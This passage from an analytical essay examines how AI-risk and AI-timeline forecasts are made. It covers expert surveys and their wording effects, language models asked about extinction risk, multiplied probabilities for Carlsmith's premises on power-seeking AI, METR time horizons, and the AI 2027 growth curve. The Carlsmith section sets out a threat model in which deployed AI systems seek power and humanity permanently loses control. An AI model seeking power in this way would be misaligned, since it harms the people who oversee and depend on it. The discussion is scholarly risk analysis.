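The 2023 survey asked about the arrival of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in two ways. Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being feasible. The other half estimated the probability that it would be feasible in 10, 20 and 40 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 50 percent after 17 years, in about 2040, for people who estimated years, and after 34 years, in about 2057,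 for people who estimated probabilities. The researchers don't know which version is more accurate, so they gave both equal weight, and the widely quoted date of 2047 depends on that decision.

The gap between tasks and occupations is even larger. The HLMI question is about every task, but the organisers also asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. The respondents gave a 50 percent chance of 2047 or earlier for tasks and 2116 or earlier for occupations. The two dates should be close, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

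Grace and colleagues can't fully explain the 69-year gap. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. The occupations question came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, attributes the later date to a requirement that machines be economically deployed as well as capable. But the question contained no such requirement. Its instructions were to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, though some respondents may have overlooked them.

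The surveys can still track change despite wording effects. The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, less than the 17-year gap between answers to the two versions of the question. But both surveys used both versions, so a constant bias would largely cancel out when the surveys are compared.

The extinction questions also have a wording problem. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the control question should get the lower probability, but it got the higher one in both years. AI Impacts suggested in 2022 that this could be noise, since different people answered the two questions, or a known bias that makes a more detailed story seem more likely. Noise is now a weak explanation, because with the larger samples of 2023, chance alone would produce a gap as large as that between 16.2 and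 19.4 less than once in 100 surveys.

A study by the team behind the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament found a far bigger wording effect among college graduates. The graduates' estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of nearly a million when the question first listed some rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, doubts that this applies to AI researchers. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025, she argues that someone who believes in a one-in-a-million risk and wants to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. She adds that respondents who had thought more about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher figures. This is a reasonable defence of the 5 percent, but nobody has tried the "1 in X" format on AI researchers.

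### The people who did not answer

About 85 percent of the people the organisers reached in 2023 didn't take part. If 47 percent of the respondents put the risk at 10 percent or more, and nothing is known about the rest, the share among everyone contacted could be anywhere from 7 to 92 percent. Under the milder assumption that 30 percent of those who didn't respond would have given such an answer, the share would be about 33 percent.

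Each extinction question got few answers because the organisers showed it only to a random subset of respondents. Critics have sometimes taken the small number as a sign that people skipped the question, but in 2023 at least 90 percent of those who saw a question answered it, and 95 percent of respondents finished the survey. Only 73 percent finished the 2022 survey. If everyone who left early would have answered below 10 percent, the often-quoted half who put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more would shrink to about 36 percent of those who started.

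Researchers already worried about AI may have replied more often, but there is good evidence that they don't account for the 5 percent median. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so most recipients couldn't have known that extinction would come up. AI Impacts also looked separately at respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and their median was also 5 percent. The evidence is weaker for the mean, because if a tenth of the respondents gave an average of 60 percent, they alone would contribute 6 of the 16.2 points. It also doesn't show that people who ignored the invitation think like people who accepted it.

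*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience of an event at Harvard answered a slightly altered version of the general question. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5 percent, which shows how different a self-selected group can be. Self-selection is only part of the likely explanation, because the audience also chose from ranges and answered more than two years later.

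In these surveys, "AI researchers" means people who publish at particular venues, and a higher response rate wouldn't add the views of people who were never invited. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, points out that the six venues don't include the main conferences on AI ethics.

### 241 language models and one answer

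In November 2026 the psychologist Julian Kauk put the general question, word for word, to 241 large language models from 33 developers. Each model had to give a probability, a 90 percent interval, the most likely cause and a short explanation. Kauk ran every model five times at each available reasoning setting and averaged the answers.

The models' median estimate was 10.0 percent and their mean 10.2. The middle 90 percent of their estimates lay between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, compared with 0 to 70 for the researchers. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 4.6 percentage points for the models and 23.0 for the researchers. Part of the difference comes from averaging five runs, which smooths out random variation. Based on Kauk's figures for consistency between runs, single answers would have a standard deviation of roughly 6 points, still about a quarter of the researchers'.

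Newer models didn't give higher estimates, but their estimates were closer together. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher ones. The typical model's estimate rose from 7.0 percent at the low end of the price range to 13.2 percent at the high end. Longer reasoning hardly changed the best guess but raised the top of the interval. Loss of control over AI was the most likely cause in 88 percent of the answers.

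Kauk argues that the models are probably echoing their training data, so the result should not be read as 241 experts independently arriving at 10 percent. The question and its published results may well be in that data, and 18 percent of the explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. The narrow spread is what you would expect from systems that reproduce an average of human writing and are then trained further to align them. The growing agreement among newer models may come from more shared data or similar training methods. Another possible sign of an echo is that the models settled on 10 percent, the figure in the most repeated claim, when the researchers' median on this question was 5 percent.

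Kauk leaves open whether the more capable models have information about their own abilities. The link between price and risk is consistent with this but doesn't establish it, because price is only a rough measure of capability. One proposed test is to withhold published estimates from training and see whether the answers stay the same. The study used a single English prompt, and Kauk stresses that model outputs are not beliefs.

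The number of sources that agree matters less than how far their errors are related. Suppose *n* estimates are equally reliable and the correlation between any two of their errors is ρ. Their average is then as accurate as the average of this many independent estimates:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the models' answers are uncorrelated, 241 models count as 241 independent respondents. If the correlation between their answers is 0.1, they count as about 10, and if it is 0.5, as about 2. At 0.5, adding another thousand models would make almost no difference. Nobody knows the correlation for questions about extinction, but it is likely to be high among models trained on much the same text. The human respondents' answers may also be correlated, because they read one another's papers and the same news.

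### What the organisers claim for their surveys

Critics often attack the surveys as bad forecasts, and Grace and colleagues themselves give reasons to doubt their accuracy. They write that the respondents are experts in AI, not forecasting, that the respondents disagree so widely that many must be far from the truth, and that the effects of question wording also make the averages less reliable. They still think people who know the technology are among those best placed to make an educated guess.

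One reason Grace gives in AI Impacts' *FAQ* for collecting such guesses is that people used to assume nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, and the surveys show otherwise. This is a strong argument, and it holds even if none of the researchers who didn't reply were worried, because some 1,560 published researchers in 2023 gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome. Grace also concedes that it is unclear how much of the worry concerns literal extinction, since some respondents wrote in other kinds of disaster.

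Her other reason is that governments already rely on guesses about how much harm a technology will do when they decide whether to hurry it along or regulate it. Grace would rather they use the stated guesses of many informed people than the unstated guesses of a few officials. That justifies asking researchers, but an official still wouldn't know whether to plan for their median of 5 percent or their mean of 16 percent. Grace recommends treating the results as rough estimates and doing more careful analysis before acting on the exact numbers.

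## Multiplying the steps of an argument

Researchers who answer a survey give a number for the conclusion and keep their reasons to themselves. The alternative is to split a claim into steps, give each step a probability, and multiply. If a claim needs A, B and C all to be true, then

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

where the bar again means "given". Suppose a company has a 60 percent chance of finishing a new AI model this year, a 50 percent chance of releasing it if it finishes, and a 20 percent chance of having to withdraw it after a release. The chance of a withdrawal is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 6 percent.

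People can dispute the probabilities being multiplied, or the assumption that the claim can't come true any other way, but not the multiplication itself, because the rule is a theorem.

### Six premises about power-seeking AI

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, used the rule to estimate the chance that by 2070 humanity permanently loses power to AI systems it can't control. The premises concern what he calls APS systems. These outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make plans and understand what they would gain from having power over people.

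| Premise, given the ones above it | Carlsmith | Running product | Range among reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 65% | 10% to over 99% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 20% to 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | 0.1% to 80% |
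| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 10% to 95% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | under 1% to 95% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 50% to 98% |

He would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. He warns readers not to rely on the result. His central estimate varies between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood, and using low and high guesses for the premises gives a range from about 1 to about 40 percent.

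In May 2022 he raised the overall figure to more than 10 percent. The report has no new numbers for the premises, so a reader can't tell which of them changed. Small changes would be enough, since raising the first five to 74, 91, 46, 74 and 46 percent doubles the result. It is hard to think of evidence that would distinguish 46 percent from 40 on questions like these.

Twelve people reviewed the report and gave their own estimates. Their overall figures ranged from 0.00002 percent, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to over 77 percent, from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares. The median was about 3 percent and the mean was about 17 percent. The ranges in the table omit one reviewer who merged several premises and one answer that may be based on a misreading.

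Splitting the argument into premises shows where people disagree, which their final figures alone would not. Thorstad gave APS systems a 75 percent chance, higher than Carlsmith did. But he gave 0.1 percent to the premise about difficulty and 0.5 percent to the one about humanity losing power, and those two answers alone lower his result by a factor of 32,000 relative to Carlsmith's.

In 2023 a group of superforecasters estimated probabilities for the same premises. Their medians were higher than Carlsmith's on the first three, at 80, 90 and 58 percent, and much lower on the last three, at 25, 5 and 40 percent. The last premise is an odd one to ask forecasters about, because whether a permanent loss of power would be a catastrophe depends mostly on values, and a good record of predicting elections and wars doesn't qualify someone to judge that.

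### Ten steps to transformative AGI

Sceptics use the method too. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) considered AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less and is already deployed at scale. They entered the essay in a contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at about 10 to 45 percent.

| Step by 2043, given the ones above it | Probability | Running product |
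|---|---|---|
| People invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| People invent a way for it to learn faster than humans do | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| People invent cheap, good robots and produce them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.74% |
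| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| Wars don't derail it | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% | 0.40% |

They concede that any framework with ten factors is "almost fated to produce low odds". If the ten steps are equally likely, each needs a probability of about 79 percent for the product to reach 10 percent, and about 92 percent for it to reach 45 percent. They defend their framework on the grounds that its steps are generic enough to cover many routes and its probabilities are properly conditional. For example, they assume that a world on its way to AGI would build chip factories and power plants much faster than today's world does, but would also face higher risks of war and regulation.

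Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate of 46 percent for making enough chips still seems low. The cost of running AGI and the difficulty of making the chips both depend on how much computation AGI needs. They write that manufacturing will be easy if AGI needs little computation and nearly impossible if it needs a very large amount. If the cost has already fallen below $25 an hour, AGI is more likely to need little computation, so the chips should be easier to make. Raising the estimate to 80 percent would bring the overall probability to 0.7 percent.

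By December 2026 nobody had built transformative AGI in the essay's sense, so strictly speaking none of the first five steps has been completed. The estimates for the two software steps, 60 and 40 percent, have held up worst. In 2023 the essay could plausibly state that no one knew how to develop the algorithms. AI systems now do expert work in mathematics and programming, which doesn't prove that current methods will extend to every valuable task but does make both estimates look too low. None of the derailments the essay lists has stopped AI development so far, but this is weak evidence because the essay predicted that the risks of war and regulation would rise as AGI came closer.

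Setting both software steps to 100 percent raises the total to 1.7 percent, which is already enough to contradict the title. Setting the cost step to 100 percent as well raises it to 10.4 percent. So the 16 percent for cost matters more than any other number in the table, but its support is weak. It depends on a guess that AGI's needs will probably fall within a factor of 10,000 of the human brain's, and on a forecast that hardware will become at most about 100 times more efficient in 15 years.

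The 0.4 percent is also a poor guide to the chance of catastrophe. A superhuman system that was expensive to run and had no robots wouldn't count as transformative here, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that some feared scenarios require only one exceptional act, whatever it costs.

### Trump's six stages

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump about a 50 percent chance at each, which came to 2 percent overall. Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* treats this as a typical case of a bad habit. Someone lists the stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a probability and multiplies them, which makes almost anything look unlikely.

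On this account, Silver's main error was not conditioning the later stages on the earlier ones. After Trump had passed four of the six stages, Silver's numbers implied a 25 percent chance that he would pass the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74 percent. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than anyone thought, and a forecaster has to imagine having learned that before giving a number for the fifth. This is hard even for people who know they should do it. The error doesn't explain the whole miss, however. Combining the markets' 74 percent for the last two stages with Silver's 50 percent for each of the first four still gives an overall chance of only 4.6 percent.

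A product is also too low if it leaves out other routes to the same outcome. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later version of the essay, notes that Trump won enough delegates to avoid the convention fight that was supposed to be his sixth stage. Carlsmith accepts that his own estimate is a lower bound for this reason, since someone might, for instance, build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the reviewers, gave the six premises probabilities that multiply to 44 percent, but his overall estimate was 65 percent. He may have been allowing for other routes, or he may have distrusted the product, since he raised the multiple-stage worry himself.

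Uncertainty that several steps share has a less obvious effect. Suppose an argument has six steps, and all of them depend on whether alignment turns out to be hard. If it is hard, each step has a probability of 0.8, and if it is easy, each has a probability of 0.5. You think the two cases equally likely. The average for each step is 0.65, and 0.65 multiplied by itself six times gives about 7.5 percent. But the right calculation takes each case separately:

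½ × 0.8⁶ + ½ × 0.5⁶ = ½ × 0.262 + ½ × 0.016 ≈ 0.139

The answer is about 14 percent, nearly twice the 7.5 percent that results from using 65 percent for all six steps. Each step that comes true is evidence that alignment is hard, which makes the next step more likely. Conditioned on the earlier steps, the six probabilities are 65, 68, 72, 74, 76 and 77 percent. Someone who uses 65 percent every time is averaging over the two cases at each step without updating on the steps before it.

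Lastly, people are reluctant to give very high probabilities. If each step gets 80 percent, ten steps multiply to 11 percent and twenty to 1 percent, so a motivated sceptic can always make the conclusion look unlikely by adding steps. A motivated pessimist can do the same to the chance of survival. If six things must all go right for humanity to survive, and each gets a generous 80 percent, the chance of survival is only 26 percent. Soares did think that survival was the outcome that needed many things to go right.

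### What happens if you don't split

Yudkowsky recommends never reasoning this way. His most scornful example was a blog post by Jeff Kaufman estimating the chance that a person frozen after death would ever be revived. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that his probabilities had been conditional all along, as he had explained in a footnote, and that he had *wanted* the answer to be high enough for him to sign up. He admitted that it is hard to imagine that the earlier steps have gone well and to grasp what that would mean. His first version also had so many categories for "other" problems that they added up to a 75 percent chance of failure, a mistake he later corrected.

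He defends the method by arguing that an unaided guess about a large uncertain event has very little basis. Listing the steps forces people to think about each one and guards against the common tendency to underestimate how long or difficult a project will be. Businesses routinely use the method to estimate what share of a website's visitors will buy something. But they have data for each step and soon find out whether the total was right, while people estimating the risk of AI catastrophe have no such data and can't soon check their answer. In a discussion on Kaufman's Facebook page, which a commenter quoted under Yudkowsky's post, someone who had made predictions for the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament team, recalled that its top forecasters broke questions down like this all the time.

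Carlsmith points out that an argument with very few premises, or a direct guess at the conclusion, can hide how many things have to be true together. He tried a shorter version with three premises at 65, 35 and 20 percent, which gives 4.6 percent, close to the result of his original six-premise version. He calls this a weak check because he was already used to thinking in terms of six premises.

A better check is to estimate the conclusion directly too and compare the two answers. The superforecasters' medians for the six premises multiply to about 0.2 percent, but their median for all six being true was 1 percent, five times higher. Quoting 0.2 percent as their view would therefore misreport it. Part of the gap could arise because a product of medians need not equal the median of the products.

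### One survey, several risks

A health economist who entered a contest on AI risk in 2022 thought people were wrong to multiply single best guesses without accounting for their uncertainty about each. The economist surveyed 42 readers of forums where AI risk is a regular topic, using Carlsmith's premises, modified to assume that AGI arrives. A computer then picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the picks, and repeated this 5,000 times. The headline figure was a 1.6 percent risk of catastrophe from AI that escapes human control.

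About half of the 5,000 results were below 3 percent, and about 5 percent were 50 percent or higher. The results cluster at the low end because a single low pick makes the whole product low, and no high pick can offset it, since even multiplying by 100 percent leaves the product unchanged.

The economist's main advice was to show this whole distribution, which is good advice because the distribution affects what a funder should do. If a risk is probably tiny but might be enormous, a funder should pay to find out which it is. A funder who is sure that the risk is middling has less to learn and can start reducing it. In this survey, the most informative question was whether people could contain an AI that was trying to seize power.

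The 1.6 percent is harder to defend. It is a geometric mean of odds, so the economist in effect multiplied the 5,000 odds together, took the 5,000th root and converted the result back to a probability. The arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, of the same results was 9.6 percent.

Suppose an event's probability is equally likely to be 1 percent or 50 percent. The arithmetic mean is 25.5 percent, and the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to 9.1 percent. A ticket that pays $100 if the event happens is worth $25.50 on average, so anyone who sells such tickets for $9.10 will lose an average of $16.40 on each. If the 5,000 results represent ways the world might be, the probability to act on is therefore the arithmetic mean.

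The geometric mean is easier to justify when the numbers are several people's forecasts of the same event. It has done well in tests on past forecasts, and changing one forecast from 99 to 99.99 percent moves it substantially but barely moves an ordinary average. The economist mildly preferred it for that kind of reason but thought neither average was a good substitute for the distribution.

Picking answers at random also breaks up the shared uncertainty, because it can combine one person's optimism about alignment with another's pessimism about containment, even if nobody holds both views. When the economist kept each respondent's answers together, the arithmetic mean rose to 17.3 percent and the geometric mean to 2.3 percent, although missing answers may explain some of the change. The same survey can therefore support a risk estimate of 1.6 percent or 17 percent, and most people who hear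 the headline figure won't know that it depended on these choices.

A long calculation can also produce more digits than its inputs had. In 2025 a blogger worked through eleven claims about AI doom, got a 30.63 percent chance of it by 2040, and then multiplied by three factors for other evidence. The factors were 0.75 because earlier predictions of doom had failed, 0.2 because superforecasters mostly expect no catastrophe, and 0.6 because AI developers and governments behave as if they expect none. The final answer was 2.76 percent, though the blogger described several inputs as guesswork.

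These factors should multiply odds, as in the earlier table of extreme figures, but the blogger applied them to a probability. Applied correctly, they reduce odds of 0.44 to 1 to 0.04 to 1, or 3.8 percent. If the factor for superforecasters were 0.5 instead of 0.2, the answer would be 9 percent. The three factors also overlap, because superforecasters already know that past prophecies of doom failed and that AI companies are continuing their work. The calculation could support nothing more precise than "a few percent", and even that depends heavily on the guessed factor for superforecasters.

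### When errors accumulate

Yann LeCun has used the same structure to argue that large language models can't become reliable by writing out long answers one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. If each token has a chance *e* of taking the answer off course, and the answer has *n* tokens, then

P(correct answer) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has a 0.1 percent chance of error, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct 37 percent of the time and one of 5,000 tokens only 0.7 percent of the time. The second figure treats the answer as an argument with 5,000 steps. Both figures rest on the strong assumptions that every token has the same chance of error, whatever came before it, and that no error can be corrected.

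The result depends heavily on the second assumption. Suppose the model notices and repairs 90 percent of its errors before they do any harm. The effective error rate falls to 0.01 percent, and the answer of 5,000 tokens is correct 61 percent of the time. If the model repairs 99 percent, that rises to 95 percent. The arithmetic is still correct, but *e* now has to mean the rate of unrepaired errors, which can't be determined from how often a model picks a wrong word.

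Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, tested a similar idea on data from the research organisation METR, which had measured how often AI agents complete tasks that take people different lengths of time. Ord found that a constant chance of failure for each minute a task takes a person fitted the results about as well as METR's own curve. Under this model, an agent has a half-life. If it completes half of one-hour tasks, it completes a quarter of two-hour tasks, and the task length at which it succeeds 80 percent of the time is about a third of the length at which it succeeds 50 percent of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, METR estimated these lengths at 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter.

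You would expect this pattern if long tasks consist of many subtasks and failing any one of them ruins the whole task. Ord took it as a sign that the agents of the time were not very good at recovering from their mistakes. But it doesn't support the idea that long tasks are out of reach. A half-life of 59 minutes means a failure rate of about 1.2 percent per minute. AI agents now often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day, and succeeding at eight-hour tasks half the time requires a failure rate of about 0.14 percent per minute. The formula fits both cases equally well. It would imply a limit only if something stopped the failure rate *e* from falling, and on Ord's reading of METR's data, that rate had been halving about every seven months.

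In February 2026 he withdrew the constant rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a curve with one more parameter, *k*. If *T* is the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, its chance of success on a task of length *t* is 0.5 raised to the power (t/T)ᵏ. A *k* of 1 gives the constant rate, and a lower *k* means that the rate of failure falls as the tasks get longer. Hamilton found values of about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The change makes a large difference away from the middle:

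| Task length compared with *T* | Success if *k* = 1 | Success if *k* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 93% | 84% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% |
| Four times | 6% | 20% |
| Ten times | 0.1% | 6% |

So agents do better on very long tasks than the half-life model predicted, and worse on short ones. METR's and Hamilton's curves fit the data about equally well, but their estimates of the task length an agent can complete 99 percent of the time differ by a factor of 20. Ord concludes that such figures are "deeply uncertain", although much useful work demands that level of reliability.

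*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a falling failure rate in curves like these can't show that agents make fewer mistakes as they settle into a task. The reason is the same as in the six-step example. Suppose half of all tasks are hard for an agent, with a half-life of 20 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of three hours. The agent completes 46 percent of one-hour tasks overall. If the same constant failure rate applied to every task, it would complete about 4 percent of four-hour tasks, but it completes 20 percent. Because nearly all of those are easy tasks, the failure rate appears to fall even though it is constant within each task.

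Running the same task several times helps distinguish these explanations. If tasks of a given length differ a lot in difficulty, an agent will tend to pass every attempt at one task and fail every attempt at another. Zhao cites an analysis in which 83 percent of METR's sets of repeated runs were all passes or all failures, compared with about 60 percent expected if the runs were independent. An agent that fails a task once will therefore often fail it again, so multiplying its failure rates as if the attempts were independent would make a string of failures look much too unlikely.

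Zhao also tested whether the early steps of a task are as easy when more steps follow. In four experiments with two openly available reasoning models, asking for twice as many steps lowered the average accuracy on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. Much of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists that the models had to work with. The error rate *e* thus depended on the length *n*, whereas LeCun's formula treats *e* as constant. In these experiments, long tasks were harder than the formula would predict from short ones. Error correction makes long tasks easier than predicted, so the formula can be wrong in either direction.

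## Timeline models built on growth curves

Forecasters use METR's measurements of AI agents to predict when AI will take over programming or research. They fit a curve to past progress and extend it until it reaches a target. The predicted date depends on where the curve starts, how fast it rises and how high the target is, but there is usually data for only the first two.

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, produced an early and influential forecast of this kind in 2020. Her report on "biological anchors" estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. If a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, it has performed about 10²⁴ by the age of 30. Cotra estimated that all the nervous systems that led to ours performed about 10⁴¹ in total. She weighted these two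 anchors and several in between, and combined them with estimates of falling hardware costs, better algorithms and developers' budgets.

The two extreme anchors are 17 orders of magnitude apart. Crossing that gap takes 17 years if the computation available to developers grows tenfold every year, and 51 years if it grows tenfold every three years. The forecast therefore depended heavily on the weights given to the anchors, which Cotra chose by judgement. Yudkowsky mainly objected that AI doesn't use computation the way brains or evolution do, so we can infer little about how much AI needs from how much they used.

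Cotra's median date for transformative AI was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040. Nobody has yet built transformative AI in her sense, so it is too early to judge either date. Single training runs have passed 10²⁴ operations without producing it, so her lowest anchor was too low if taken at face value, though she had given it little weight.

### What a time horizon measures

Cotra now works at METR, whose time horizons are based on what AI systems have actually done. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's researchers gave 170 tasks, mostly in software, to both people and AI agents, and fitted an S-shaped curve to each AI model's results:

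P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/T)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *T* is the 50 percent horizon, and *b* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *b* is 1, the 80 percent horizon is a quarter of *T*. The horizons of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and faster from 2024.

The estimates for individual models are very uncertain. According to *How to game the METR plot*, a critical LessWrong post, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) gives its successor, Opus 4.6, a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than 12 times the bottom, which is about 15 months of progress if horizons double every four months.

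Cotra doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally. METR's suite had few very long tasks, and researchers had often guessed how long people would need for them. Opus 4.6 could also do nearly everything in the suite, so it was hard to tell how much better it was than other strong models. Before Opus 4.6, *How to game the METR plot* had already criticized people for drawing large conclusions from just 14 samples. It also notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60 percent of the tasks that take people one to two hours, yet got a horizon of 59 minutes because it solved none of those that take two to four hours.

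In November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, AI models had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The same article reports that the *original* plot showed a doubling every four months. That figure is closer to the recent rate, and a forecaster who used it for the whole period since 2019 would badly overstate how fast the early models improved.

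The trend in time horizons can be less uncertain than the horizon of any one model. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent. But accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't affect the doubling time. It does change the forecast date for reaching a given horizon, but at four months per doubling, a factor of 2.3 moves that date by only about five months.

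METR also found modest effects when it varied its own assumptions. In its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), capping task length at eight hours lowered the 50 percent horizons by 10 to 15 percent.

Two other problems matter more for forecasts. One is that equal multiples of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the fast growth METR saw as models passed through the easy range could come from the scale itself.

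The other problem is that an AI model's horizon differs by kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are around 20 times longer on software tasks with easily checked results than on METR's suite, and two or three times shorter on typical internal tasks at AI companies. The two estimates differ by a factor of 40 to 60, which is nearly two years of progress if horizons double every four months. Anyone using METR's curve to forecast the automation of AI research has to decide which kind of work that research resembles.

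### A curve that reaches infinity

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Almost a million people visited its web page within weeks. The story came with research supplements and simulation code, so it looked more like a forecast than most fiction does. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the timelines model, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the story's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the group began writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's had always been later.

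The timelines model estimates the arrival date of a "superhuman coder", roughly an AI that can do an AI researcher's coding 30 times as fast and as cheaply as a person. The simpler of its two methods starts with an 80 percent time horizon of 15 minutes and extends that horizon to a target. Lifland set the target at 10 years of human work, and his co-author Nikola Jurkovic set it at 1.5 months. Each gave at least a 40 percent probability to "superexponential" growth, in which every doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before.

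The write-up described this curve in words only. A computational physicist who blogs under a pseudonym worked out the equation in a long critique in June 2025. Write T₀ for the length of the first doubling and *a* for the fraction by which each doubling is shorter than the last. The doublings take T₀, then T₀(1 − a), then T₀(1 − a)², and so on, so the time needed for *n* of them is the sum of a geometric series:

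t = T₀ × (1 − (1 − a)ⁿ) / a

Rearranging gives the number of doublings after time *t*:

n = ln(1 − at/T₀) / ln(1 − a)

The horizon after *n* doublings is H₀ × 2ⁿ, where H₀ is the starting horizon. Substituting for *n* gives

H = H₀ × (1 − at/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − a))

The exponent is negative, so the horizon becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero, at t = T₀/a. The forecasters' central value for T₀ was 4.5 months and *a* was 0.1, so the horizon becomes infinite at 45 months. The table compares this curve with one that keeps doubling every 4.5 months, counting 2,000 hours as a year of work.

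| Months from start | Each doubling 10% shorter | Constant doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 12 | 1.9 hours | 1.6 hours |
| 24 | 38 hours | 10 hours |
| 36 | 5 years | 64 hours |
| 42 | 6,800 years | 161 hours |
| 45 | infinite | 256 hours |

The starting horizon doesn't affect when the horizon becomes infinite, because infinitely many doublings fit into the 45 months. When a Reddit user started the simulation at 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035 because the other growth curves took much longer.

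A curve that becomes infinite can still be a decent approximation before that point, as the physicist accepted, and the simulation stops at the target. A more practical problem is that the choice of target has little effect on the date when the curve is superexponential. Lifland's target is 80 times Jurkovic's, or 6.3 doublings. Growing from one to the other would take more than two years with a constant doubling time, but it takes under eight months on the superexponential curve. Two people with very different ideas of what a superhuman coder must be able to do will get similar dates because of the curve's shape.

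The curve's shape depends heavily on *a*. The curve reaches infinity in 90 months if *a* is 5 percent and in 30 months if *a* is 15 percent. The original model attached no uncertainty to *a* or to the starting horizon, even though METR gives error bars for the horizon.

Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth to speed up because someone who can manage a 100-year project probably needs few new skills to manage a 1,000-year one, whereas going from one-day to ten-day tasks takes many. The physicist replied that near the end of the curve, the horizon would go from 1,000 to 10,000 years of work in about five weeks, and that developers couldn't add much computing power, data or staff that quickly. Both points seem reasonable. The first makes some acceleration plausible on very long tasks, but it doesn't justify choosing 10 percent or starting the acceleration at 15 minutes.

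### What went into the simulation

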